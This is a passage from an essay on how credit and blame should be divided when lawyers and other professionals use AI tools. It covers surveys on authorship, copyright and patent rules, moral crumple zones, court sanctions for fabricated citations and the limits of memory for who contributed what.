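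In *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, Scripter (2024) asks how much achievement automation removes overall. He distinguishes a weak thesis, that automation removes some chances for achievement, from a strong one, that it leaves fewer chances in total. He accepts the weak thesis. The strong one also requires that automation destroy more chances than it creates, which he thinks Danaher and Nyholm have not established.

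Scripter describes two ways automation could create chances for achievement. In "achievement spread", a tool takes over a subordinate task, which lets less skilled people do better at the main one. His example is diagnostic AI in medicine. A specialist at a famous hospital may lose her edge in spotting cancers, but a doctor in rural West Virginia can now diagnose as well as she does and save patients who would otherwise have died. In an "achievement swap", a tool frees people's time for other tasks worth achieving. An economist told Scripter that statistical software had relieved economists of much difficult calculation, and that they now spend the time on the concepts behind their models.

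One worry about achievement spreading is that healing is not much of an achievement when it is easy. Scripter imagines a company that sells ordinary people the power to cure any illness by touch, and he admits that their cures might not be achievements at all. He thinks real doctors differ because diagnosis is only one of their tasks and the others remain hard. He expects achievement to spread where the automated task is subordinate, where it is part of a set of challenging activities, and where one person's success doesn't reduce another's.

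These conditions are harder to meet than they look. A model that reads the contract, finds the relevant clauses, works out the cost of leaving and drafts the advice has taken over most of the bundle, and what remains for the lawyer may not be very hard. A law firm's rewards are also unlike health. If the model makes every junior lawyer's memos excellent, the clients are all better off, but an excellent memo no longer helps anyone win a promotion. Khanna, Putterman and Song swapped inventing an algorithm for checking and simplifying one, and it is far from clear that this is an equal achievement.

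Scripter also doubts that the warehouse workers are a good example. Choosing a route between shelves was never much of an achievement, and picking items at speed for a whole shift still counts as one on Bradford's theory, which requires only difficulty and competence. Scripter thinks these workers have lost control, because a handheld scanner sets their route and lets managers track how fast they move. He calls this an "autonomy gap". The name matters because managers who believed the problem was a lack of achievement might respond with contests and prizes and leave the scanners as they were.

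The gap is real in the weak sense that some people lose the chance to achieve things they used to achieve. It is little comfort to them that someone elsewhere has gained a chance. The strong thesis is a forecast about the whole labour market, and neither side has the data to settle it.

### Why blame doesn't shrink with credit

In *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* (2023), Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues, including Danaher and Nyholm, argued that using a language model makes credit harder to earn but leaves the standard for blame unchanged. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) calls this claim influential. If it is right, losing credit is harder to accept than it would be if blame shrank too.

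The argument that people can deserve blame for harmful text they produce with a language model, but little credit for good text, rests on two moral premises and a factual one. The first moral premise is that recklessness or negligence is enough for blame, so a person who carelessly causes harm can be responsible for it even if she never meant to cause it and put no effort into it. The second is that credit requires some effort, talent or sacrifice. The factual premise is that people can use a language model to produce good text with very little of any of these.

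Neither moral premise is special to AI. A driver deserves blame for running a red light but no praise for stopping at one. Language models have made the two standards apply to the same piece of work more often. Before them, a lawyer who put almost no effort into a memo usually produced a bad one. Now she can pass on a model's draft almost unread. She deserves little credit if the advice is right, but she deserves blame for not reading it carefully if the advice is wrong.

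The asymmetry between credit and blame is largest for this kind of careless user. A lawyer who checks each clause against the contract shows effort and skill and is no longer negligent, so she has a better claim to credit and less exposure to blame. Routine checks, such as whether the client's name is correct, seem to earn her no praise, because people don't usually earn praise for doing their duty. But she does seem to deserve credit for catching a superseded contract that most of her colleagues would have missed.

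I would therefore treat the asymmetry as a risk

 of careless use, and not as a fixed cost of using AI at all. Porsdam Mann and colleagues' way of putting it, that AI makes credit harder to earn, is also slightly misleading. Credit requires effort, talent or sacrifice, as it always did. The difference is that a good memo is now weaker evidence that its author supplied any of them.

### Robin's blog post

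Three of those fourteen contributors and four other researchers then tested whether the public sees it this way. In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (2024), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues told participants about Robin, who publishes a blog post online. In one version, Robin enters short prompts into a standard language model, which writes the post. In another, the model has had extra training on Robin's earlier writing. In the third, Robin writes the post by hand with information from the internet. Some participants were told that the post was full of useful information and did a lot of good, and others that it was full of harmful disinformation. Each participant read one version and rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved, from 0 to 100.

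The final sample was 1,802 people in the United Kingdom, the United States, China and Singapore. The table gives the change in the average rating compared with the version in which Robin used no AI.

| | UK | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, standard model | −18.5 | −24.7 | −11.8 |
| Credit, model trained on Robin's writing | −4.2 | −7.2 | −6.7 |
| Blame, standard model | +11.4 | +5.5 | −3.1 |
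| Blame, model trained on Robin's writing | +13.2 | +2.7 | +2.2 |

In all three countries, Robin got significantly less credit for using a standard model than for working unaided. Blame rose significantly in the UK with either kind of model and did not change significantly in the other two countries. Singapore is missing from these comparisons because a programming error showed the no-AI group there some information about language models before they gave their ratings, and the researchers discarded that group's data. The remaining participants in Singapore gave Robin 17.6 points more credit for using the personalised model than the standard one, but without the no-AI group, we can't tell whether Robin got less credit with either model than for working unaided.

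Participants in the same experiment also gave more blame than credit everywhere, but this is weaker evidence for the asymmetry than these comparisons because they did so even when Robin used no AI. Blame and credit were also on separate scales, as Earp and colleagues point out, so 60 points of blame may not be comparable to 60 points of credit.

In every version of the story, Robin skims the post before publishing it. The skimming can't explain the differences between the versions, but it limits what we can conclude about more careful people. It gave participants a reason to blame Robin, whoever wrote the post. As one American participant put it, "If you publish it under your name, it's your responsibility." If Robin had spent a day checking the model's facts, participants might have given Robin much more of the credit and much less of the blame. The experiment tested a careless user, for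 whom the asymmetry should be strongest.

Training the model on Robin's writing restored roughly three quarters of the lost credit in the UK and the US. In China it restored less than half, and even that improvement could be due to chance. Earp and colleagues report that credit for using the personalised model was statistically indistinguishable from credit for working by hand. But average credit was lower with the personalised model in all three countries, and with fewer than a hundred people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of a few points.

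Participants who gave more credit to the Robin who used a personalised model often said that the post drew on Robin's own earlier work. That is reasonable, but it rewards skill that Robin had in the past. A lawyer could train a model on ten years of her own memos, stop drafting, and slowly lose the ability to draft. A partner who thinks as these participants did would go on giving her nearly full credit as she got worse. Personalisation may narrow the achievement gap, but it makes credit a less reliable guide to what a person can do now.

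The experiment measures what people think Robin deserves, which may differ from what Robin actually deserves. It also dates from the summer of 2023, when far fewer people had used these models, and opinions about what counts as normal help may have changed since.

### Help from a model and help from a colleague

A worker who uses a tool is sometimes better compared with one who had a colleague's help than with one who worked alone. Before the firm bought a model, the junior lawyer might have asked a colleague. In *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?*, He, Houde and Weisz (2025) asked 155 knowledge workers at a large technology company to imagine writing something at work with a partner, which was an AI system for half of them and a human colleague for the rest. Participants then rated what authorship the partner should get for different kinds of help, on a scale from −3 (the participant is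 the sole author) through 0 (equal authorship) to +3 (the partner is the sole author).

| What the partner did | Credit to an AI | Credit to a colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected spelling and grammar | None (−2.74) | Acknowledgement (−2.15) |
| Narrowed the scope | Acknowledgement (−1.69) | Secondary author (−1.38) |
| Added new ideas | Secondary author (−1.03) | Secondary author (−0.79) |
| Wrote about half the text | Secondary author (−0.67) | Equal author (−0.16) |
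| Turned notes into a coherent text | Equal author (−0.04) | Equal author (0.17) |
| Wrote all of it | Main author (2.05) | Sole author (2.70) |

Participants gave more credit for changes to content than for changes to form, and more for writing text than for recommending changes. They did not base credit on word count alone, which fits the earlier research that *Who Shaped What?* (2026) reviews. More surprisingly, they gave an AI more credit for turning their notes into a coherent text than for contributing new ideas. If a model turned a lawyer's rough notes into a memo, these participants would have given the model and the lawyer equal credit, though the lawyer may think of the model's work as clerical help.

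For nearly every kind of help, the AI got less credit than a colleague would have, though the differences for new ideas and for turning notes into text were small enough to be due to chance. Participants explained that a person spends effort and a machine does not, that a person has to start the work and answer for it, and that readers can't write to an AI with questions. The AI also got less credit for writing a complete text on request (1.85) than for doing so unprompted (2.48), perhaps because participants counted the request as part of the work.

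The user keeps any credit that the AI doesn't get, so these workers would lose less credit by asking a model for help than by asking a colleague. Earp's participants, however, took credit away from Robin for using a model at all. The two findings are compatible, because the first compares a model's help with a colleague's and the second compares it with no help. The surveys also differ in whose work participants judged. He and colleagues asked participants about their own writing, and suspect that this made the participants generous to themselves, while Earp and colleagues asked about a stranger. *Social Judgments of Generative AI Users*, a 2026 review, also finds that people judge AI use differently as users and as observers.

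A partner is an observer, so he will probably give the junior lawyer less credit than she gives herself. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers who rated others marked them down for relying on AI, giving that reliance about 36% as much weight as accuracy. Such a penalty could be fair if it reflects how little the person did, but not if the partner marks her down by the same amount even though she caught the model's worst mistake.

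### Bylines, copyrights and patents

Even with a complete log of what the lawyer and the model each did, the partner would not know how much credit to take away. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) makes this point about professional work in general, and says the answer depends on the obligations and norms of the setting. Most offices have no written norms about credit for work done with a tool, but journals, copyright offices and patent offices do, and each rewards something different.

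Journals refuse to list a model as an author, however much it wrote. *Nature* and *Science* had both adopted this rule by 2023, and the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose four criteria appeared in the previous section, did the same that year. Porsdam Mann and colleagues thought a model could arguably meet two of the criteria, by helping with the design or analysis and by drafting the manuscript. It fails the others because it can't approve a paper in the sense that makes a researcher accountable for it, or answer questions about its integrity. The editors therefore exclude models because models can't answer for the work. A byline identifies the people who will defend the paper, and a researcher who meets the criteria with a model's help gets the same byline as one who worked alone.

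Some journals also publish a list of who did what. He and colleagues mention a standard set of categories called CRediT, which more than 120 journals were using by 2019. Under such a system, Khanna, Putterman and Song could claim credit for validating their algorithm without claiming to have conceived it. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), which proposes rules for AI-assisted work in information theory, calls for this kind of description for proofs, because "human-proved" and "AI-proved" both leave out too much. If a model supplies a key step and people check it, the paper should say that the step came from the model and that people verified it. That seems right, and it would also have suited Alpöge, who could say which early choices were his.

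Copyright in the United States requires a human author. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tested the rule by applying to register a picture with his machine as its only author, and a federal appeals court ruled against him in March 2025. Cases are harder when a person guided the machine. Jason Allen entered at least 624 prompts to make an image that won a prize at the Colorado State Fair, and in 2023 the Copyright Office refused to register it because he would not give up his claim to the parts the model had made. In January 2025 the Office concluded that prompts alone do not give users enough control over what current systems produce. Users can own what they wrote themselves, as well as their creative changes to the output or their creative arrangement of it.

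The Office applies a test of control, much as the Supreme Court did when it credited Sarony with posing Oscar Wilde. Effort doesn't count under this test, so the number of prompts Allen wrote didn't help his claim. Other countries have different rules. In early 2025, He and colleagues noted that two Chinese court decisions had allowed copyright in AI-generated content, and that British law gave copyright in a computer-generated work to whoever made the arrangements necessary for it. None of this would help the junior lawyer get her bonus, since American law generally treats the employer as the author of what employees write for their jobs.

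Patent law credits an invention to whoever conceived it, meaning whoever formed a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. Someone who only builds or tests another person's idea is not an inventor. Stephen Thaler named a machine as the inventor on two patent applications, and in 2022 a federal appeals court held that an inventor must be a human being. In November 2025 the Patent Office withdrew guidance that had applied the test for joint inventors to people working with AI. It now treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment, and asks whether a person conceived the invention.

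Crediting an invention to the person who conceived it works well when a chemist has an idea for a drug and uses a model to refine it. But if she only describes a disease and the model returns the complete structure of a working molecule, she may not have conceived anything, however carefully she tests it afterwards. The model can't be the inventor either, so her company might be unable to get a valid patent. This is the closest thing in current law to a true achievement gap. Tigard argued that a good result with nobody to praise leaves no one worse off, but here the company would be worse off without a human inventor.

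## Who answers when the output is wrong?

When a tool's output harms someone, the victim looks for a person to hold responsible, and professional work nearly always has someone's name on it. A junior lawyer who signs a memo is answerable for it. She may also be liable, meaning that a court or her profession can make her pay or penalize her in some other way. But being answerable or liable doesn't show that the error was her fault.

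### Harm that nobody controlled

Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines that learn would cause harms for which we can't fairly hold anyone responsible. He started from the principle that a person is responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among suitable alternatives. For ordinary machines, this principle divides responsibility clearly between the user and the maker. A man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible because everyone knows what candles do, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible because no user would have expected it.

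A machine that learns upsets this division. Matthias imagines an office elevator that adapts to the building's traffic and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an expensive meeting. Nobody in the building gave a wrong command. The maker can say that the elevator had changed its own settings since leaving the factory and that nobody could have predicted what it would do. A language model raises a similar difficulty even if it learns nothing new in the office, because neither the lawyer nor the maker can predict which memo it will get wrong.

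The main reply to Matthias is that people can have duties concerning a machine whose behavior they can't predict. The lawyer doesn't know which citation will be false, but she can look up every one. Her firm chooses the tool and decides how much time she gets to check its output. The maker can test the tool and warn people about its errors. Matthias grants in a footnote that a maker might be responsible for selling adaptive elevators without advertising their dangers.

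He was less impressed by statistics, because a low average error rate guarantees nothing about the next case. But duties of care have always been based on averages. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found error rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools, including ones that retrieve documents before they answer. A lawyer who has read that article knows to check every answer, even though she can't tell which ones are wrong.

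Matthias also considered having a human check the machine. For a program that looks for lung cancer cells, he called it the "trivial solution" to have an expert verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it. He rejected this because the program was meant for places that had no expert. Law firms have many experts, so the legal profession could adopt this solution.

A Nebraska case shows that this solution lets a court decide who must answer for a brief without deciding who or what wrote it. On 4 December 2026, the state's Supreme Court decided *State v. Smith*, in which a lawyer's brief had cited two cases that did not exist. She admitted that she hadn't checked enough and couldn't explain the citations, but said that nobody had used generative AI to write that part of the brief. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that the court never established where the citations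 came from. The court struck them and the arguments that depended on them, referred her to its disciplinary counsel, and repeated that lawyers must verify their authorities whether or not they use AI.

Existing duties still leave some gaps. If the maker, the firm and the lawyer all did what they should and a false figure got through anyway, nobody was at fault. Matthias notes that society already deals with such accidents by sharing the cost, for example through insurance. That is tolerable if such cases are rare. But the reply depends mostly on the person who checks the output, and on her being able to check it.

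### The nearest human

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied accidents in which that assumption failed. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A "moral crumple zone" is a person who absorbs the blame for a system's failure despite having had little control over it, which protects the machine's reputation.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps. This made the accident worse, but they were acting on wrong information. Managers had also known for weeks about trouble with the pipe that clogged and set off the accident. Within two weeks, a front-page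 headline blamed human error.

Elish's other main case is closer to deskilling. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the crew to fly the plane. The plane stalled. A pilot can recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but one of the junior pilots kept raising it, and all 228 people on board died. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in Airbuses, where pilots monitor more than they fly. Some commentators have therefore named deskilling as a main cause of the crash, though never-skilling may be a more accurate term for these two pilots.

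News reports concentrated on the crew and said less about the sensors, which Airbus already knew could ice up and had begun to replace on that model. Elish also points out that regulators certify an autopilot as working properly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. Under this standard, if the handover fails, only the pilot can be said to have malfunctioned.

The pilots made a fatal mistake, which Elish doesn't dispute, but she argues that they got more of the blame than their share of the control justified. Since she offers no way to measure control, almost anyone in trouble could claim to be a crumple zone. It helps to ask whether the person had the information, authority and ability to prevent the harm. A lawyer reviewing a model's draft usually has the information, because she can open the contract and the cited cases. She has the authority if she can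 refuse to sign, which is easier for a partner than for a junior lawyer with thirty memos due by Friday. Her ability to prevent the harm depends on her skill.

### Automation and the hard cases

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about chemical plants and similar industries, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why operators might lack skill when they most need it. Designers automate the tasks they understand well and leave operators the ones that are too hard to automate. Because the machine does the routine work, operators get little practice, and even experienced ones may become inexperienced after years of watching it. Yet they usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

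Her argument covers knowledge as well as manual control. People more easily retrieve what they use often, and they learn how a process works by acting on it and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would not have those skills.

Bainbridge thought that monitoring was even harder than taking over. Laboratory studies had found that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Making the operator keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She also called checking the computer's decisions "an impossible task". If a company lets a computer decide because human judgement isn't good enough, it makes little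 sense to ask a human to judge whether the computer decided well.

A law firm gives its junior lawyers a similar task when it buys a model because the model reads contracts better than they do, then asks them to check its output. The comparison is limited, because a contract doesn't change while the lawyer reads it, she can take an afternoon over it, and checking a quotation is much easier than finding the right case. The half-hour limit probably tells us little about reading memos. The point about practice applies better, since a lawyer who never drafts gets no feedback on her drafting.

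### Could she have caught it?

Bainbridge's account of lost practice makes blame harder to assign fairly. It is fair to blame someone for missing an error only if she could have caught it. Relying on a tool can make a lawyer less able to catch its errors, so as she loses skill, she can fairly be blamed for fewer of the errors she misses. Her profession still holds her answerable for all of them. The credit–blame asymmetry discussed earlier was worst for careless users, but this lawyer may be reading every line as carefully as she can.

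A lawyer might object that "could have caught it" is the wrong standard, because courts in negligence cases generally ask what a reasonably competent professional would have done. A surgeon can't escape liability by proving that he lacks the necessary skill. This is sensible because patients can't test their surgeons in advance. But the rule determines who should bear a loss without showing that the surgeon could have done better. It also depends on other surgeons keeping their skills. If a whole profession loses a skill, the reasonably competent professional loses it too, and the standard that victims rely on may fall.

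How much skill a check requires also depends on the error. In *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, Hicks (2026) sorts AI's legal mistakes by what catches them. A free lookup tool will catch a case that doesn't exist, and a careful reader will notice when a real case doesn't support the point. A citator, which tracks how later courts treated a decision, will show if a higher court has overturned it. But only a lawyer who knows the client and the case will catch a weak argument, such as an unnecessary concession. According to Hicks, research on AI-written briefs found that even the strongest models sometimes make such concessions.

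Loss of skill is no excuse for a fake citation, because a lawyer who can no longer draft a paragraph can still search for a case by name. Loss of skill is a much better excuse for a needless concession, which reads like ordinary legal writing. Anyone who wants to hold her responsible for the concession needs a reason that doesn't depend on her present ability to spot it.

### Blaming the choice to rely on the tool

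One possible reason to blame the lawyer is that she brought the inability on herself. We blame a drunk driver for a crash even if he was too drunk to steer, because he chose to drink. Similarly, we might blame her for letting the model do her drafting for years, when she could have foreseen that she would get worse at it.

This works for people who chose freely and knew the risk, but not for a trainee who never had the skill or a worker whose employer made the choice. Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, interviewed 22 American recruiters about their use of generative AI. Many felt they had to use it because management demanded it, applicants were using it too, or they couldn't keep up otherwise. The recruiters believed they had the final say over whom to hire, but the AI was writing job requirements, interview rubrics and summaries of candidates, so it had already shaped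 the decision. Surati and colleagues also found a risk of deskilling, most severe among junior recruiters. The sample is small and the recruiters described their own work, so the study can't show how common any of this is, but it does show that someone can come to depend on a tool without really deciding to.

Sometimes a person may never choose to use the tool. In 2026 a senior English prosecutor cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026) quotes the Guardian's understanding that the precedent came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search. Two judges called her explanation unsatisfactory. Her fault was failing to check the case, and it would be a stretch to trace that to a decision to rely on AI.

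It is hard to blame someone for relying on a tool, even by free choice, when each step was reasonable. If the model saves the lawyer two hours on a routine memo, she does nothing wrong by using it, and no single memo makes her lose the skill. She is therefore harder to blame than the drunk driver, who could have stopped drinking on a particular evening.

### What a signature accepts

Professions generally avoid these questions by treating a signature as a promise. Whoever signs accepts liability for the work, regardless of who wrote it or how well she could check it. The client then knows whom to go to, and nobody has to reconstruct who wrote what. The signer also has a reason to check the work before signing. Other areas of law, such as the law on defective products, also impose liability without fault, and it needn't imply that the person who pays did anything morally wrong.

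American courts take roughly this line with lawyers who file fabricated citations, although the lawyers they punish have usually been careless as well. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions on AI-invented material, which had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). Most involve people who represent themselves, but Hicks reports that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. In England and Wales, a search of published judgments found at least 25 cases affected by AI problems in 2026 (Bot Mutiny, *England and Wales Courts*, 2026).

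These figures count decisions, many of which ended with a warning, and they leave out every fake that nobody noticed. On 12 October 2026, Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 587 American entries involving lawyers, 116 of which the database marked as professional sanctions. Where a lawyer had to pay, the median amount was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204, in an Oregon case called *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*.

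The best-known case is still *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a New York judge fined two lawyers $5,000 in 2023 for a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. Some recent penalties are heavier. In June 2026 the federal appeals court for the western states ordered lawyers to pay $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) reports that an Ontario lawyer learned the same month that they must pay the provincial regulator that sum. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York lawyer had to pay nearly $39,000 to the opposing lawyers who uncovered his false citations.

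Bar associations have mostly applied existing duties to the new tools. Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in 2024, how much a lawyer must check a tool's output depends on the tool and the task. Florida's courts have gone further with a rule requiring filers to verify that their authorities exist and are cited accurately.

Penalties depend heavily on what the lawyer does after someone finds the error. This year, a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming. A Delaware federal judge found that three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct over one brief but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the third had received the brief at the last minute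 and took responsibility anyway. The courts seem to want lawyers to answer for their work by explaining and correcting it, as well as by paying for it.

*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware case from November 2026 in which Richard Rollo used an AI search tool to draft and condense arguments for a brief. He gave the citation check to a junior attorney and a paralegal and filed the brief without verifying the citations himself. When the other side complained of invented quotations, he filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions of the cases. The judge ordered him to personally pay $2,500.

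Rollo chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and led training on the subject, so he presumably knew how to read a case. Someone who had lost that skill could have signed the same brief and paid the same $2,500, but might have been unable to write a proper correction. *When No One Owns the Judgment* calls a conclusion that nobody is prepared to stand behind an "unowned judgment". It proposes that institutions identify the decisions for which a person must be able to explain the reasoning, respond to a challenge and make corrections. If the partner had the junior lawyer defend her memo before signing it, the junior lawyer's signature would commit her to something she had shown she could do.

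Without a check like this, the signing rule can turn a junior lawyer into a crumple zone. Her job requires her to sign, so she bears the risk of the tool's errors while the firm keeps the savings.

### Making the firm or the maker pay

The firm has more control than she does over most causes of error. It picks the tool, sets the deadlines, and decides whether junior lawyers ever draft anything unaided. If it has to pay for errors, it has a reason to keep its reviewers in practice. Formal Opinion 512 lends some support to holding the firm responsible, since it requires managing lawyers to set clear policies on the use of generative AI.

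But a policy can also protect the firm. Rollo's firm required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 of its employees had completed AI ethics training. The judge treated these safeguards as exceptional circumstances and didn't hold the firm jointly responsible. That seems fair in this case, since Rollo ignored a reasonable rule. If other courts follow the ruling too readily, though, the result will resemble the autopilot certificates. Once a firm's policy requires a human to review everything, every error that reaches a client counts as the reviewer's failure, even if she had no time to review the work or had lost the skill to do it.

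The Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, shows when the maker should answer for a wrong output. When a technician entered a certain wrong series of commands too quickly, the machine gave a dose but displayed an error that meant it had not, so the technician gave another. Except for patients' reports of pain, the technicians had no way of knowing that anything was wrong. Six known accidents involved massive overdoses, and at least one patient died. Elish contrasts the case with her crumple zones because the investigation traced the error to the software and the lawsuits went against the manufacturer.

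Unlike a technician, who can't see radiation, the lawyer can open the cited case. A maker can fairly say that it sold her a drafting tool and that she agreed to check the drafts. This defence works for fake citations but is weaker for subtle errors that few users could catch, especially if the maker advertised the tool as reliable. But the maker never sees most of the contracts, and it can't know that a particular client would rather renegotiate than leave. Making it liable for every bad memo would hold it responsible for failing to consider facts that only the lawyer had.

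The fairest arrangement probably splits responsibility. The signer should answer for the memo and take the blame for any check she could have made but skipped. The firm should pay for errors its deadlines and training made likely, and the tool's maker should pay for faults a competent user could not have discovered. Courts would then have to establish some difficult facts, including how much skill the signer had, which they would not have to do under a simple signing rule.

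### A better tool and a worse reviewer

Liability gives a firm a reason to reduce errors, but not necessarily to maintain skill. Suppose a model makes a serious error in 5% of memos and the junior lawyer catches 60% of these errors. Then 2% of memos (5% × 40%) go out with a serious error. The table shows what happens if she loses skill and the firm then buys a better model.

| | Tool's error rate | Errors she catches | Memos that go out wrong | Per 1,000 memos |
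|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5% | 60% | 2% | 20 |
| She loses skill | 5% | 30% | 3.5% | 35 |
| The tool improves | 2% | 30% | 1.4% | 14 |
| If she had kept her skill | 2% | 60% | 0.8% | 8 |

The firm gets better results with the new tool than it did at the start, although its reviewer is half as good. Even without review, it would send out 20 wrong memos per 1,000, the same number as with the old tool and the skilled lawyer together. A manager who cares only about results might keep the reviewer only if she costs less than the six errors she catches per 1,000 memos would.

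The better tool makes it less likely that a client gets a wrong memo, but a client who does get one has just as much reason to complain that a reviewer with the lawyer's old skill might have caught the error. If the lawyer at her best would have caught everything she catches now, and more, she would have caught 6 of the 14 errors that now reach clients and 15 of the 35 that did before the tool improved, which is three in seven both times. It would be unfair to blame her for the 6 she would once have caught if she can no longer see them and lost the skill by working as the firm told her to. The client's complaint is then mainly against the firm, which could have had 8 wrong memos instead of 14.

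The example assumes that her catch rate stays at 30% as the tool improves. It might fall, because errors become rarer and the remaining ones may be subtler. If it fell to 10%, 1.8% of memos would go out wrong, which is still better than at the start. The outcome could be worse only if the remaining errors were also more harmful. A needless concession, for example, may well do more harm than a fake citation that the other side spots in a day.

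Something similar may be happening in the courts. Robert reports that Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and that Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools. If he is right, the numbers can fall without any lawyer checking more carefully. Likewise, a firm that counted only complaints would see its wrong memos fall from 20 to 14 and might conclude that its review was working better. To discover that the reviewer's catch rate had halved, it would have to give her memos with known errors. Bainbridge warned against making a live system fail more often just to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. The firm should therefore plant the errors in practice memos.

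## Can records, memory or disclosure show who did what?

To divide credit and blame fairly, a firm has to know what the junior lawyer did and what the model did. The easiest way to find out is to ask her, but if the partner asks a week after she sent the memo whose idea it was to threaten termination, she may answer in good faith and still be wrong.

### What people remember a week later

In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of memory on 184 people in the United States and Britain. Each participant got eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans. They entered five ideas of a few words each for every problem, then expanded each idea into a sentence. They worked alone on half the ideas and half the sentences, and pasted in text from a chatbot for the rest. About a week later they saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 they had never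 worked on. For each sentence they remembered, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI, and whether they had written the sentence alone or with AI.

| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Right about the idea | Odds of being right about the idea | Right about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 12.2 to 1 | 91.5% |
| AI | Participant | 37.7% | 0.6 to 1 | 79.0% |
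| Participant | AI | 64.0% | 1.8 to 1 | 80.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 3.8 to 1 | 89.2% |

When participants had thought of an idea and written it up themselves, they were right about whose idea it was 92.4% of the time and wrong 7.6% of the time, so the odds of being right were 12.2 to 1. The odds were 95% lower when the AI supplied the idea and the participant wrote the sentence, and 86% lower when the participant supplied the idea and the AI wrote the sentence. Accuracy fell by less than the odds did. In the worse case it dropped by about three fifths, from 92.4% to 37.7%, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. Since there were only two possible answers, participants claimed about 62% of the AI's ideas in that case as their own.

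People have the most trouble remembering who did what in mixed work, where either the person or the AI supplied the idea and the other wrote the sentence, because they seldom store where an idea came from. According to the theory that Zindulka and colleagues use, they work it out later from traces in memory, such as the effort of finding the right word. Someone who puts an AI's idea into her own words will remember that effort, and may conclude from it that the idea was hers. Confusing the idea with the sentence in this way gives her a wrong answer only in mixed work, because otherwise both came from the same source.

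The design of the test may have made this confusion more likely, since participants saw only the sentences and had to recall the ideas behind them. Zindulka and colleagues also used a statistical model to separate remembering from guessing, and estimated that participants remembered the source of 39% of the ideas they recognised and 62% of the sentences. When participants guessed, they tended to credit themselves with ideas and the AI with sentences. A lawyer who takes an argument from a model and writes it up in her own words will therefore have trouble remembering whose argument it was, and her mistakes will tend to be in her own favour.

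Participants overrated their accuracy by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences. When they had written up an AI's idea, their confidence about its source averaged 80 out of 100 and was hardly higher when they were right than when they were wrong, so the partner can't learn much from how sure the lawyer sounds.

A lawyer might do better than these participants, who were working on other people's problems and didn't know that anyone would test their memory. She would probably remember the argument that saved a client. But every idea in the experiment had one known source, while the lawyer and the model may both revise an idea in a real memo many times. She may also have to remember for longer, because courts and journals sometimes ask about AI use months after the work was done.

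### Tracing ideas through a conversation

The firm could keep a provenance record, a log of what a person and a tool each did on a piece of work, instead of relying on her memory. *The HaLLMark Effect* (2023) describes an early tool that Hoque and colleagues built for writers. It stores the writer's prompts, highlights text that the AI influenced and puts the writer's exchanges with it on a timeline. DraftMarks, a tool that Siddiqui and colleagues presented in 2026, also displays traces of the writing process so that readers can see where AI was involved.

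Knowing who typed each word isn't enough to show who did what. In *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026) imagine two students. One types an entire essay herself after a model has proposed its thesis and reorganised its main paragraphs. The other specifies every goal and constraint over a hundred turns and uses the model as a typist. If credit were based on a keystroke log, the first student would get more than the second.

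Their system, CoTrace, tries to trace the decisions instead. It uses language models to break a conversation into small actions, such as making a request or handing over a draft. It then lists the requirements that the finished work had to meet, and finds the actions that created or changed each one. An action can influence a requirement directly, by stating it, or indirectly, as when a model's question makes the user think of something she wants. CoTrace also labels each action by its role, mainly "shaper" for proposing goals and requirements or "executor" for carrying them out. It calculates a participant's contribution to a requirement as

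M(p, ρ, r) = Σ I(a → r),

where p is the participant, ρ the role and r the requirement. I(a → r) is the influence of an action a on that requirement, and the sum covers all of p's actions in that role.

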